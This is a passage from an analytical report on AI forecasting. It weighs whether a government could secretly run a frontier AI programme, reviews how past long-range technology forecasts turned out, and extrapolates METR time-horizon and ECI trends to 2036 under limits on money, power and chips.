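They first calculate that if the government spent $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware and chips improving by 30% a year, a 100-day training run could reach 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Their second calculation extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers to estimate a stock of about 27 million H100-equivalents. They conclude that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by the end of 2027, about 500 times the compute used for Grok 3. Their spending calculation assumes the faster, less precise arithmetic.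 On the assumptions in the table, 27 million H100s would provide about half of the 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. Berg and Ho think the government could supply this much electricity, since companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired plants in 2027 and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority. They are less sure that it could get enough chips, especially if a war over Taiwan interrupted production. Developers also need time for experiments before a very large training run, and extra money can only partly shorten that time.

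Berg and Ho estimated what is possible. They did not predict that such a project would happen, and they left open how secret it would be. But a project of this size could hardly be secret, because 27 million H100s is more than all the chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. The AI companies would lose the computers that serve their customers, who would notice within hours.

Berg and Ho estimate that the project would put compute only about two years ahead of its existing trend. About one of those years would come from combining the resources of American companies, which would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have. So spending on chips would not produce a lead of decades, even in an effort as large as Apollo.

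### China's possible hidden capacity

The 1.12 million chips attributed to China would provide 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days if they were all as fast as H100s and the Chinese government used them all to train one model. If it had also secretly acquired the million chips that are unaccounted for, the total would be 7.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than the estimate for the leading American company. In theory, the Chinese state could therefore train a frontier model.

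To match the American companies' compute, a classified Chinese government programme would have to take chips from Chinese companies that need them. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all released models in 2026 and have to serve users. Epoch AI estimated in May that their best open-weight models were about four months behind the closed models on sale. If the government had taken most of the country's computing capacity, these companies would have had little left to keep up with. The government could have taken a smaller share with less visible effect, but then it would have less compute than the American companies.

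Foreign observers know less about China than about the United States. They can photograph Chinese sites from space but cannot fly over them without permission or inspect electricity bills, and published counts of data centres probably miss many Chinese ones. Smuggled chips would appear in the records as missing or as the property of a company elsewhere. In May 2026 US rules barred exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, which gave buyers there a reason to conceal purchases. A hidden Chinese project with tens of thousands of chips is therefore more plausible than a hidden American one of the same size. But it would still have to overcome a shortage of compute to get ahead, and the case that China has a lead of many years is no better than the case that the United States does.

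### Narrow military systems

A government may well have the best AI in the world for certain military tasks. An agency that wants to recognise a submarine by its sound, or a missile launcher in a radar image, needs recordings and pictures that no company has. It doesn't need a model that can also write software and answer legal questions. A thousand H100s running for 100 days provide a sixth of GPT-4's training compute, which is plenty for many specialised models, and analysts would probably not recognise the site in satellite images.

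The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses images of the Earth. In December 2023 it asked for proposals for a new type of generative model to extract precise information from its satellite and ground-level pictures. Its director of innovation told Bajak that existing models did not understand basic geography. If the agency now has a model that does, it may be years ahead of the public at this task, and private demand may be too small for any company to catch up.

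Such systems account for some of the claims about secret AI. Rhombus Power said it had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months early, with 80% certainty. The company was selling the system when it made this claim, and one successful prediction is weak evidence without a count of the failures. The system forecasts events from thousands of streams of public data, so it is not a rival to ChatGPT or Claude, however accurate it is. Agencies can also combine the two kinds of AI. The US military has added large language models to Maven, which helps its staff choose targets. In such a combination, the data and the connections to weapons may be secret, while the general model comes from a company.

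### Observations that would change the conclusion

The most direct evidence of a separate government programme would be a growing stock of chips with no known owner. If that stock rose from one million to five million while companies were still short of chips, somebody would be accumulating them. A data centre of several hundred megawatts with no apparent customers would also be suspicious, as would cloud companies with far too little revenue for the capacity they had built. Neither would identify the user, but each would give journalists and foreign intelligence services something to investigate.

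A classified programme would also seem more likely if the NSA lost access to every leading commercial model and did not try to regain it, if Congress approved tens of billions of dollars for computing with no sign that suppliers were installing commercial models on it, or if dozens of well-known researchers left the leading companies within a year for jobs they would not discuss. A run of cyber attacks that relied on flaws no commercial model could find would be stronger evidence, if investigators could show that AI had found the flaws.

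A government could also get ahead without building anything, by taking control of a company's unreleased model and forbidding its sale. This would require no new chips or buildings, so counting them would not reveal the takeover, and customers would notice only that an expected release had not happened.

The argument from compute would weaken if training needed much less of it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and better distributed training to let small sites do more of the training. If a company matched GPT-6 Astra using 10,000 H100s, a government could do the same in a single disguised building.

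## How past ten-to-thirty-year technology forecasts turned out

Old forecasts whose dates have passed offer some evidence about whether anyone can say today what AI will be like in 2040 or 2050. Several researchers have counted the successes in collections of such forecasts. The success rates they found range from about a quarter to about three quarters, but they counted in such different ways that the figures aren't directly comparable. Comparisons within a single collection are more useful, and in those, forecasts about computing have often done better than the rest.

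### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned long-range forecaster, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge the list after the century ended. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds independently graded each forecast on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), where 2 meant "Okay" and 3 meant "Not Yet". A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% were accurate by this standard.

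Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% were correct in computing and communication, compared with less than 50% in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts directly to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. Albright's explanation is that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967 and continued to do so. Lower costs also let more people experiment with the technology, which helped keep the trend going.

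The panel members disagreed widely about how many of the forecasts had come true, and the vaguer items divided them most. Even number 71, one of the panel's four favourites, can fail on a strict reading. It predicted inexpensive, high-capacity communication at worldwide, regional and local levels for homes and businesses, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". A generous scorer would say this had happened by 2000, because optical fibres, which are light pipes for laser signals, crossed the oceans and international calls had become cheap. A strict scorer would require cheap, fast service in homes around the world. In 2000 only about one person in fifteen used the internet, and most connected homes used an ordinary telephone line that was too slow for good video. The strict scorer would therefore grade the forecast "Not Yet", which is a failure under Albright's rule.

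Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities for individual items, but wrote that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen. He supports this reading with the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 are probabilities between 17% and 83%, so each item on the main list should have had a chance above 83%. If Muehlhauser is right, Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. Untrained people are also overconfident when answering general-knowledge questions, but they are right 70–80% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure.

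### Larger collections of forecasts

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a bigger study to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) collected 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and the RAND Corporation. All were for at least ten years ahead, and most concerned population, the economy, energy or the environment rather than technology. Her team checked 435 of them and counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. That allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one.

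About 35% of the forecasts succeeded. The success rate was highest for numerical trend extrapolation (48%), followed by qualitative trend analysis (41%), mathematical models (38%), scenarios (30%) and expert opinion (16%). But almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, and half of the successful numerical trend forecasts came from a single NASA report. The gap between these two methods may therefore be due as much to the reports' subjects or authors as to the methods themselves.

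Mullins found similar success rates at every forecast horizon, with 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The permitted error grows with the horizon, so these rates don't show that a thirty-year forecast is as reliable as a ten-year one. Mullins calculated how often a random guess would succeed if the event were equally likely at any time in a 59-year period. A guess would succeed 12% of the time at a ten-year horizon and 32% of the time at a thirty-year horizon. The ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guessing. For forecasts beyond 20 years, a guess would succeed between 23% and 38% of the time, depending on their exact length, so their 36% is not clearly better. The comparison is artificial, because a sensible person would not consider all 59 years equally likely, and Muehlhauser finds it unconvincing.

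Mullins's test does not support her conclusion that every method beats an uninformed guess, because she tested only whether a method was significantly worse than guessing. With a few extreme errors removed, expert opinion scored 17%, against 21% for a guess. The sample was too small to show that the experts were worse, but the result doesn't show that they were better.

An earlier project by the same group, published by Fye and colleagues in 2013, covered about 300 technology forecasts. Among these, forecasts of more than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than those about other technologies, though the reason was not clear from the data.

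Kott and Perconti (2018) report the highest overall score, an average accuracy of 0.76 (where 1 is perfect) for forecasts made in the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Forecasts about collecting and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new kinds of weapon. Kott and Perconti could use only published information, so a working but secret weapon could make a correct forecast look wrong. For example, a 1965 forecast that public-key encryption would exist by 1975 would have looked wrong because GCHQ kept its 1973 method secret.

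Another approach is to study forecasters who are not famous for their forecasts. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a 2022 study he commissioned from Arb Research on predictions in the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb's researchers searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and scored predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Many predictions gave no date, so the researchers assumed the writer's average horizon. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their telephone screens. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

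Karnofsky also cites two assessments of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. His predictions for 2009 were true about as often as they were false, but his predictions for 2019 were false almost three times as often as they were true. Kurzweil made both sets at the same time, so comparing them gives better evidence that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens than comparing different authors does. However, his predictions for 2019 may also have been bolder.

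| Study | Forecasts scored | Horizon | Rule for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967 | Up to 33 years | Average panel grade of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Mullins | 435, from 16 reports | 10 years or more | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technologies, from the 1990s | 20–30 years | Average score between 0 and 1 | 0.76 |
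| Karnofsky, on Asimov | 52, plus 14 ambiguous | 30 years or more | Scorers' judgement, ambiguous cases left out | 44% |
| Karnofsky, on Clarke | 277, plus 48 ambiguous | 30 years or more | Same | 47% |
| Karnofsky, on Heinlein | 60, plus 7 ambiguous | 30 years or more | Same | 32% |
| Karnofsky, on Kurzweil | Predictions from 1999 | 10 and 20 years | True or "weakly true" | About half; about a quarter |

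### Energy use and world politics

Energy forecasts usually state numbers, which makes them easier to check. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) examined forecasts from 1950 to 1980 of how much energy the United States would use in 2000. Most were too high, and the forecasters underestimated the uncertainty in their forecasts. They had not foreseen that Americans would respond to the oil embargoes of the 1970s by using energy more efficiently. Energy use had followed a long, steady trend, much like computing costs, but that trend changed when energy prices changed.

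The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run the most careful tests of expert forecasts, on politics and economics. Experts gave probabilities for questions with fixed answers and clear dates. Some forecasts looked as far as 25 years ahead, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published his main results in 2005. Tetlock later wrote that there was no evidence that experts could predict anything in these fields ten years ahead beyond "the excruciatingly obvious". People often cite his finding that accuracy fell towards chance within five years. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser notes that the measured fall was smaller than such statements had led him to expect.

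Tetlock and colleagues (2023) have since scored judgements made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. These things change slowly, so a simple count of correct answers would have been a poor test, because someone who always predicted "no change" would have been right about most countries. Specialists did better than other experts on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so expertise can help at long horizons, but only on some subjects.

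### Why a high score can mislead

That problem also affects technology forecasts. Some are so easy that getting them right proves little, and nobody recorded how hard they seemed at the time. So although 45% of the innovations Kahn and Wiener listed in 1967 happened, that figure doesn't show whether they chose well. They chose well if informed people at the time would have given the innovations a 20% chance on average. If those people would have said 60%, the list did worse than common opinion expected.

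Whether a forecast counts as accurate can also depend on whether it is judged by the level, the change or the date. One forecast that Mullins collected, from 1972, was that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, an error of less than 3%. But the level was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecaster overestimated the rise by about a quarter. The concentration reached 380 around 2005, so the forecast is a success under Mullins's rule, which allows an error of eight years for a 28-year forecast.

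Average scores such as Kott and Perconti's 0.76 are also ambiguous. An average of 0.75 could mean that three quarters of the forecasts came true and the rest failed completely, or that half came true and the other half were each half right. Someone deciding whether to build a factory based on one forecast needs to know which it was.

Arb's results depend on how one counts ambiguous predictions. Asimov scores 44% if his 14 ambiguous predictions are left out, 35% if they are all counted as wrong, and 56% if they are all counted as right. Scorers also disagree about predictions that look clear. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this as incorrect, but a reader commenting on Karnofsky's essay disputed the score. People first flew in space in 1961 and landed on the Moon in 1969, so the prediction was right unless Heinlein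 meant something like regular passenger flights.

Even the number of predictions in a text is uncertain. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had AI models repeat part of Arb's work on a newspaper article by Asimov. Across runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o found 6 to 17 predictions in the article, and o1 found 12 to 17. In a typical run, ten predictions matched ones that Arb had found, and seven of those ten received the same score. When the scores differed, the model's was usually harsher.

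Mullins tried to reduce such disagreements with fixed definitions. "Few" meant three, "significant" meant more than 15%, and "likely" meant that the event would happen. This makes scoring consistent, but the forecasters may have meant something else. For example, a 1964 forecast said that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942, so the checkers suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast.

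Selection also biases the record, because people reprint and discuss forecasts that came true or failed spectacularly and forget the dull ones. Open Philanthropy chose Mullins's reports partly for their analytical rigour, so they are probably better than the average report of their time. Her team could not check more than 40% of the usable forecasts, often because the information was missing. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the team's two sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

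### How much the record can teach

Muehlhauser studied old forecasts to learn how accurate new ones would be, and concluded that he could learn little from them. He cites vague wording, missing data and the lack of a baseline, and adds that long-range forecasters almost never say how confident they are. A 50% success rate is excellent if they were 50% confident but terrible if they were 90% confident. Long-range forecasters also have little reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. Nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random either, so a method may have succeeded only because it was used on easier questions. Even a good study of this kind might not apply to people who forecast different things in a different way, as Open Philanthropy's own staff do.

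Karnofsky thinks Muehlhauser's evidence supports a more favourable view of long-range forecasting. He accepts that old forecasters were overconfident, but thinks they could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. Three novelists who made little effort to weigh evidence still got a third to a half of their predictions right, decades ahead. He argues that modern researchers who spend thousands of hours on a forecast should do at least as well, and that even a 50% chance of a drastic change this century would be worth preparing for.

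His argument depends on the predictions having been difficult, and the evidence that they were is weak. Arb's scorers rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5 by how far they thought it departed from the conventional wisdom of its time, but they did so decades later, when they already knew what had happened. On the predictions they considered difficult, Asimov was right in 10 of 21 clear cases and Heinlein in 1 of 17. These records differ too much to give futurists a single success rate that one could apply to a new forecast, and it would have been hard to know in 1950 which of the two to believe.

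The strongest evidence against Muehlhauser's pessimism is that computing forecasts did better than those in other fields. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found this, in collections of forecasts that differ in date, authors and scoring method. Neither a lenient panel nor the forecasters' skill can explain the gap between fields in Albright's study, because the same panel judged every field and Kahn and Wiener wrote the whole list. But the computing items may have been easier. For example, "pervasive business use of computers" was a fairly safe prediction in 1967, when large companies already used them.

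Forecasters also found it much easier to predict the direction of computing than the numbers. In 1968 the electronics company RCA predicted that the United States might have as many as 220,000 computers by 2000. RCA was right that the number would grow, but by 1989 the country already had about 45 million, roughly 200 times RCA's highest figure for 2000.

### Early forecasts of AI

AI forecasts have the added problem that forecasters seldom define what they are predicting. The 1964 RAND report predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that beats people at chess would count. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997, so a generous scorer could accept the forecast, though a strict one would object that Deep Blue could only play chess.

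Some early predictions were more specific. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which was plainly wrong by 1985. That same year, 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That forecast also failed, but one failure is weak evidence against a probability that may have been only slightly above 50%.

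In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer could pass for a person at least 30% of the time after five minutes of written conversation. When Jones and Bergen ran such a test in 2024, people took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations. The date Turing predicted was therefore about 24 years too early, a much smaller error relative to his horizon than Simon and Newell's.

Other forecasts were too pessimistic. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at the board game Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated one of the world's best players 19 years later. Simon and Newell's estimate was too short by a factor of about four, and Hut's was too long by a factor of about five. If a twenty-year forecast could be wrong by as much, the event might come in 4 years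 or in 80. But these examples are famous because the errors were large, so the typical error may be smaller.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts contradicted one another so much that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. Predictions that had already failed also resembled those whose dates had not yet passed, so there was no obvious sign that forecasters had learned from earlier mistakes.

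The collection partly confirms the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. The most common prediction was that it was 15 to 25 years away. More than a third of the predictors gave a date in that range, but most did not. In a 1972 poll by the AI researcher Donald Michie, 67 British and American computer scientists divided roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and longer. The collection probably exaggerates how optimistic researchers were, because someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has less reason to publish a date for it.

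A long series of failed predictions does not prove that the next one will fail. If people predict every year that human-level AI is twenty years away, they will be wrong until it actually is twenty years away. The failures are a good reason to distrust an exact date, especially from someone who sounds certain of it. They are weaker evidence that human-level AI is still far off, since forecasters who expected it in 1985 did not have today's computers or models to judge from.

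Forecasts of narrow abilities were more accurate when the forecaster had past measurements to extrapolate from. In 1990 Kurzweil looked at how fast chess programs were improving and predicted that one would beat the best human players by 2000. Deep Blue did so in 1997, three years early, which is just close enough to count as a success under Mullins's rule. Simon and Newell had no such measurements in 1958, when chess programs could barely play a full game. Forecasters of human-level AI before 2015 had no agreed scale for measuring progress or agreed score that would count as human.

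## Extending measured AI trends by decades

Forecasters of more general AI now have measured trends to extend, as Kurzweil had for chess programs. METR's time horizons start with models from 2019, and the ECI covers most leading models since 2022. Either trend is easy to extend to 2036 or 2056, but estimating how wrong the result could be is harder. The record of other technologies helps with that estimate.

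### How errors grow with the forecast horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They extended the trend in the years before a past date and compared the forecast costs with the actual ones. Each forecast used only the five preceding yearly changes, which allowed them to make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years.

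In their model, the logarithm of a cost changes every year by an average amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent. After a bad year, the technology continues from its new, worse position and does not catch up with the old trend line. The expected error is then:

(error ÷ *K*)² = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

Here *h* is the number of years ahead, *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The *h* term accounts for new shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The *h*²/*m* term accounts for error in the growth rate, which is estimated from an average over a few years. The forecast repeats that error every year. The fraction in front adjusts for *K* being an estimate too.

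The AI data from 2019 to 2026 contain about seven yearly changes, so *m* is about 7. For a ten-year forecast, *h* + *h*²/*m* is 10 + 100/7 = 24.3, and its square root is 4.9. The expected error is therefore about five times a typical yearly shock, before the other corrections.

| Error as a multiple of the yearly shock, *m* = 7 | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of *h* + *h*²/*m* | 4.9 | 8.8 | 12.6 |
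| Full formula | 6.0 | 10.8 | 15.4 |
| Full formula, if good and bad years come in runs | 8.0 | 14.3 | 20.5 |

The last row is included because Farmer and Lafond found that actual squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicts. Good years tend to follow good years, so shocks cancel out less than they would if they were independent. Their correction is only approximate for a record as short as seven years.

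At 30 years, a misjudged growth rate accounts for about four fifths of the squared error in the first row, and new shocks for the rest. In a long-range forecast, the slope of the trend is therefore a bigger concern than its starting point.

Turning these multiples into an error for AI requires the size of the yearly shock. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows faster than DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their collection. If their relationship still holds at that speed, a typical yearly shock would multiply or divide the horizon by about 2.5. Under the full formula, a ten-year forecast would then be wrong by a factor of about 260, which equals nearly five years of average progress. The error would rise to about eight years of progress for a 20-year forecast and twelve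 for a 30-year forecast.

These figures may be too low. Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, such as nuclear electricity, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which those would be. They had far less data for long horizons than for short ones, and at the longer horizons progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. They also studied costs, which have natural units, unlike AI abilities.

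### The time horizon in 2036

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The table therefore extends the trend from 16 hours, the last reasonably firm point, using three doubling times. It counts 2,000 hours as a working year and 40 working years as a career.

| Doubling time | Time until the horizon is one working year | Time until it is a whole career | Horizon after ten years |
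|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.3 years | 4.1 years | 8.6 million working years |
| 7 months | 4.1 years | 7.2 years | 1,160 working years |
| 12 months | 7.0 years | 12.3 years | 8 working years |

The 8.6-million-year horizon has no practical meaning. METR counts only coherent tasks that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. A job of 8.6 million working years would have occupied the Manhattan Project's 100,000 workers for 86 years. Nobody could time a skilled human doing it, so no test could show that an AI system had reached that horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the measure, explains that a system with an infinite horizon could complete tasks of any length that humans can complete, but would not be arbitrarily capable.

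The longest of the three doubling times is three times the shortest, yet after ten years the horizons differ by a factor of about a million. But on these assumptions, the horizon reaches the length of a whole career between 2030 and 2038 in all three cases. A forecast of when AI will reach a given level is therefore much less sensitive to the doubling time than a forecast of its level in a given year.

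Even a one-year horizon would not mean that AI could do every job. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR bases the human times on skilled people who are new to the project, and they need longer than people who already know it.

### The dispute over the doubling time

Estimates of the doubling time depend on the starting year. With its January task suite, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. The previous suite gave 109 days for the period since 2024. METR measured how long humans took on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

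*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to test how much uncertainty in how long the tasks take people matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and all of them could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ. At a doubling time of four months, that error would shift a predicted date by only about five months.

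Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a human two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth since GPT-4, whose horizon was under four minutes, came from this easier range. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025, with a horizon of an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached more than five hours that November. The horizon doubled roughly every four months between those two models, so the easier range does not explain the recent pace.

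The more serious objection is that work outside the tests may follow a different trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research tasks than the extrapolations imply, and that the difference is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

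METR accepts part of this argument. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and it found that AI did worse on messier tasks. But it also found similar exponential growth in several other fields. If AI's horizon on messy work is 100 times shorter but also doubles every four months, messy work is only 2.2 years behind. If that horizon doubles once a year instead, AI will need almost 14 years to progress from ten-minute tasks to tasks that take a working year.

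METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker where they needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than humans at judging philosophical arguments. These two tasks are too few to establish a separate growth rate for judgement, but they support Naam's claim that progress in coding is a poor guide to all research work.

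The data also cannot show when growth will level off, because an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve because small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. Extrapolating to 2046 means assuming that growth will not level off before then.

### The ECI in 2036

The ECI rises by a roughly constant number of points each year, so extending it seems less absurd. At 14 points a year, the record would rise from Claude Fable 5.2's 174 to 314 by November 2036.

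The best score on the public index rose by about 7 points in 2023, 16 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 20 so far in 2026. These changes average 14 points, with a standard deviation of nearly 6. With only four yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond's full formula gives an error of about ten times the yearly shock. The ten-year forecast is then a gain of 140 points, give or take 57.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which developed the method behind the index, made a shorter extrapolation. It estimated progress at 0.55 units a year on its original scale, or about 13 ECI points, and extended that trend three years to October 2028. The line passes through roughly 167 in November 2026, 7 points below the actual record, though Epoch AI has changed the set of benchmarks since the paper was published. The paper also found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been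 too low, because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. Both errors came from assuming a constant growth rate.

A score of 314 is also no easier to interpret than a horizon of millions of years. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of METR's time horizon rises linearly with their capability score. By their conversion, a gain of 140 points would make the horizon more than two billion times longer. Extending the score requires benchmarks that the best models still fail, and nobody has written ones that would separate a score of 250 from one of 314.

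### Limits on money, power, chips and data

Both trends have depended on rapid growth in computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), exponential growth in compute, algorithms and data is technically feasible until around 2030. Experts disagree about whether shortages of energy and high-quality data will force developers to change their methods after that. More than half of a ten-year forecast, and most of a thirty-year one, therefore covers years when growth at the present rate may no longer be possible.

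If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, money would run out first. Even if chips improved by 30% a year, as in Berg and Ho, spending on the largest training cluster would have to triple annually. A million H100s, roughly what the largest run may use today, cost $45 billion at Berg and Ho's price. The cluster for the largest run would cost $4 trillion by 2030 and about $38 trillion by 2032, which is more than the annual national income of the United States. Longer training runs and less precise arithmetic would delay the problem by only a year or two.

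Electricity supply would limit growth somewhat later. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) estimates that 1% of the world's power could run enough current chips for about 10^23 operations per second. The 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count provide about a fifth of that if they are as fast as H100s. If total capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold each year and chips become 40% more efficient each year, AI would use 1% of the world's present power supply by about 2029, 10% by 2033 and all of it by 2037. Even doubling the world's power supply would delay that limit by only about 14 months.

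Chip factories are a limit mainly because they take years to build, so their output cannot follow a sudden jump in demand. Data is a less certain limit, because developers can produce new training material in coding and mathematics by letting a model attempt problems and checking the answers automatically. Newsroom America notes that this is harder where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

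These limits make it very unlikely that compute will keep growing fourfold a year beyond the early 2030s, but none of them would stop AI progress on a particular date. Even if spending levelled off, compute could still grow by 30% a year as chips improved.

### How far progress would slow with compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a simple model in which an AI system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, so both factors grow more slowly when a company's total compute does. The growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows at half the rate, the time horizon does too.

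To check one part of this, they compared models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the algorithms stay nearly the same and only the compute changes. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory predicts, over about four orders of magnitude. The curve flattened slightly at the top, however, and they do not consider two families decisive evidence.

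They then used OpenAI's projection of its computing costs, which the press reported in September 2025 and in which growth slows from about 2028. This forecast puts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If the flattening in their data is real, the delays are longer. OpenAI may have changed its plans since, so the size of the delay matters more than the dates.

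By the same proportionality, if compute grows fourfold a year until 2030 and then by 30% a year, a doubling time of seven months would lengthen to about three years. The horizon in 2036 would then be 3.6 working years instead of the 1,160 extrapolated earlier. Starting from a four-month doubling time, it would be about 350 working years instead of 8.6 million.

The result depends on how much algorithms can improve without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the bottleneck, which excludes R&D feedback from software alone. When they also allowed for human researchers, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%.

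Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would add about 0.3 units, or 7 ECI points, a year even if training compute stayed constant. If the index rose 14 points a year until 2030 and 7 afterwards, it would reach about 272 in 2036 instead of 314. But developers made those past improvements while their compute for experiments was growing quickly. The estimate is also very uncertain. The calculated yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability ranged from none to 50-fold, depending on which family of models they used.

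### What a hidden lead changes

The extrapolations so far have started from public models. Suppose the non-public frontier is two months ahead, as the America First Policy Institute estimates, and both improve at the same rate. An event that the public trend puts in November 2036 then happens in September 2036, and one it puts in November 2056 happens in September 2056.

If horizons double every four months, a non-public model with a two-month lead has a horizon about 1.4 times as long as the public model's, or about 23 hours when the public model's is 16. With the same lead and doubling time, the ratio is the same ten years later. Even a two-year lead would move each forecast date by only two years, which is less than half the typical error of a ten-year forecast.

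A hidden change in the growth rate has a much larger effect. If progress inside a company doubles in speed and stays that fast, ten years of expected progress takes five years, and thirty years takes fifteen.

| What outsiders don't know | Event expected in 10 years | Event expected in 20 years | Event expected in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
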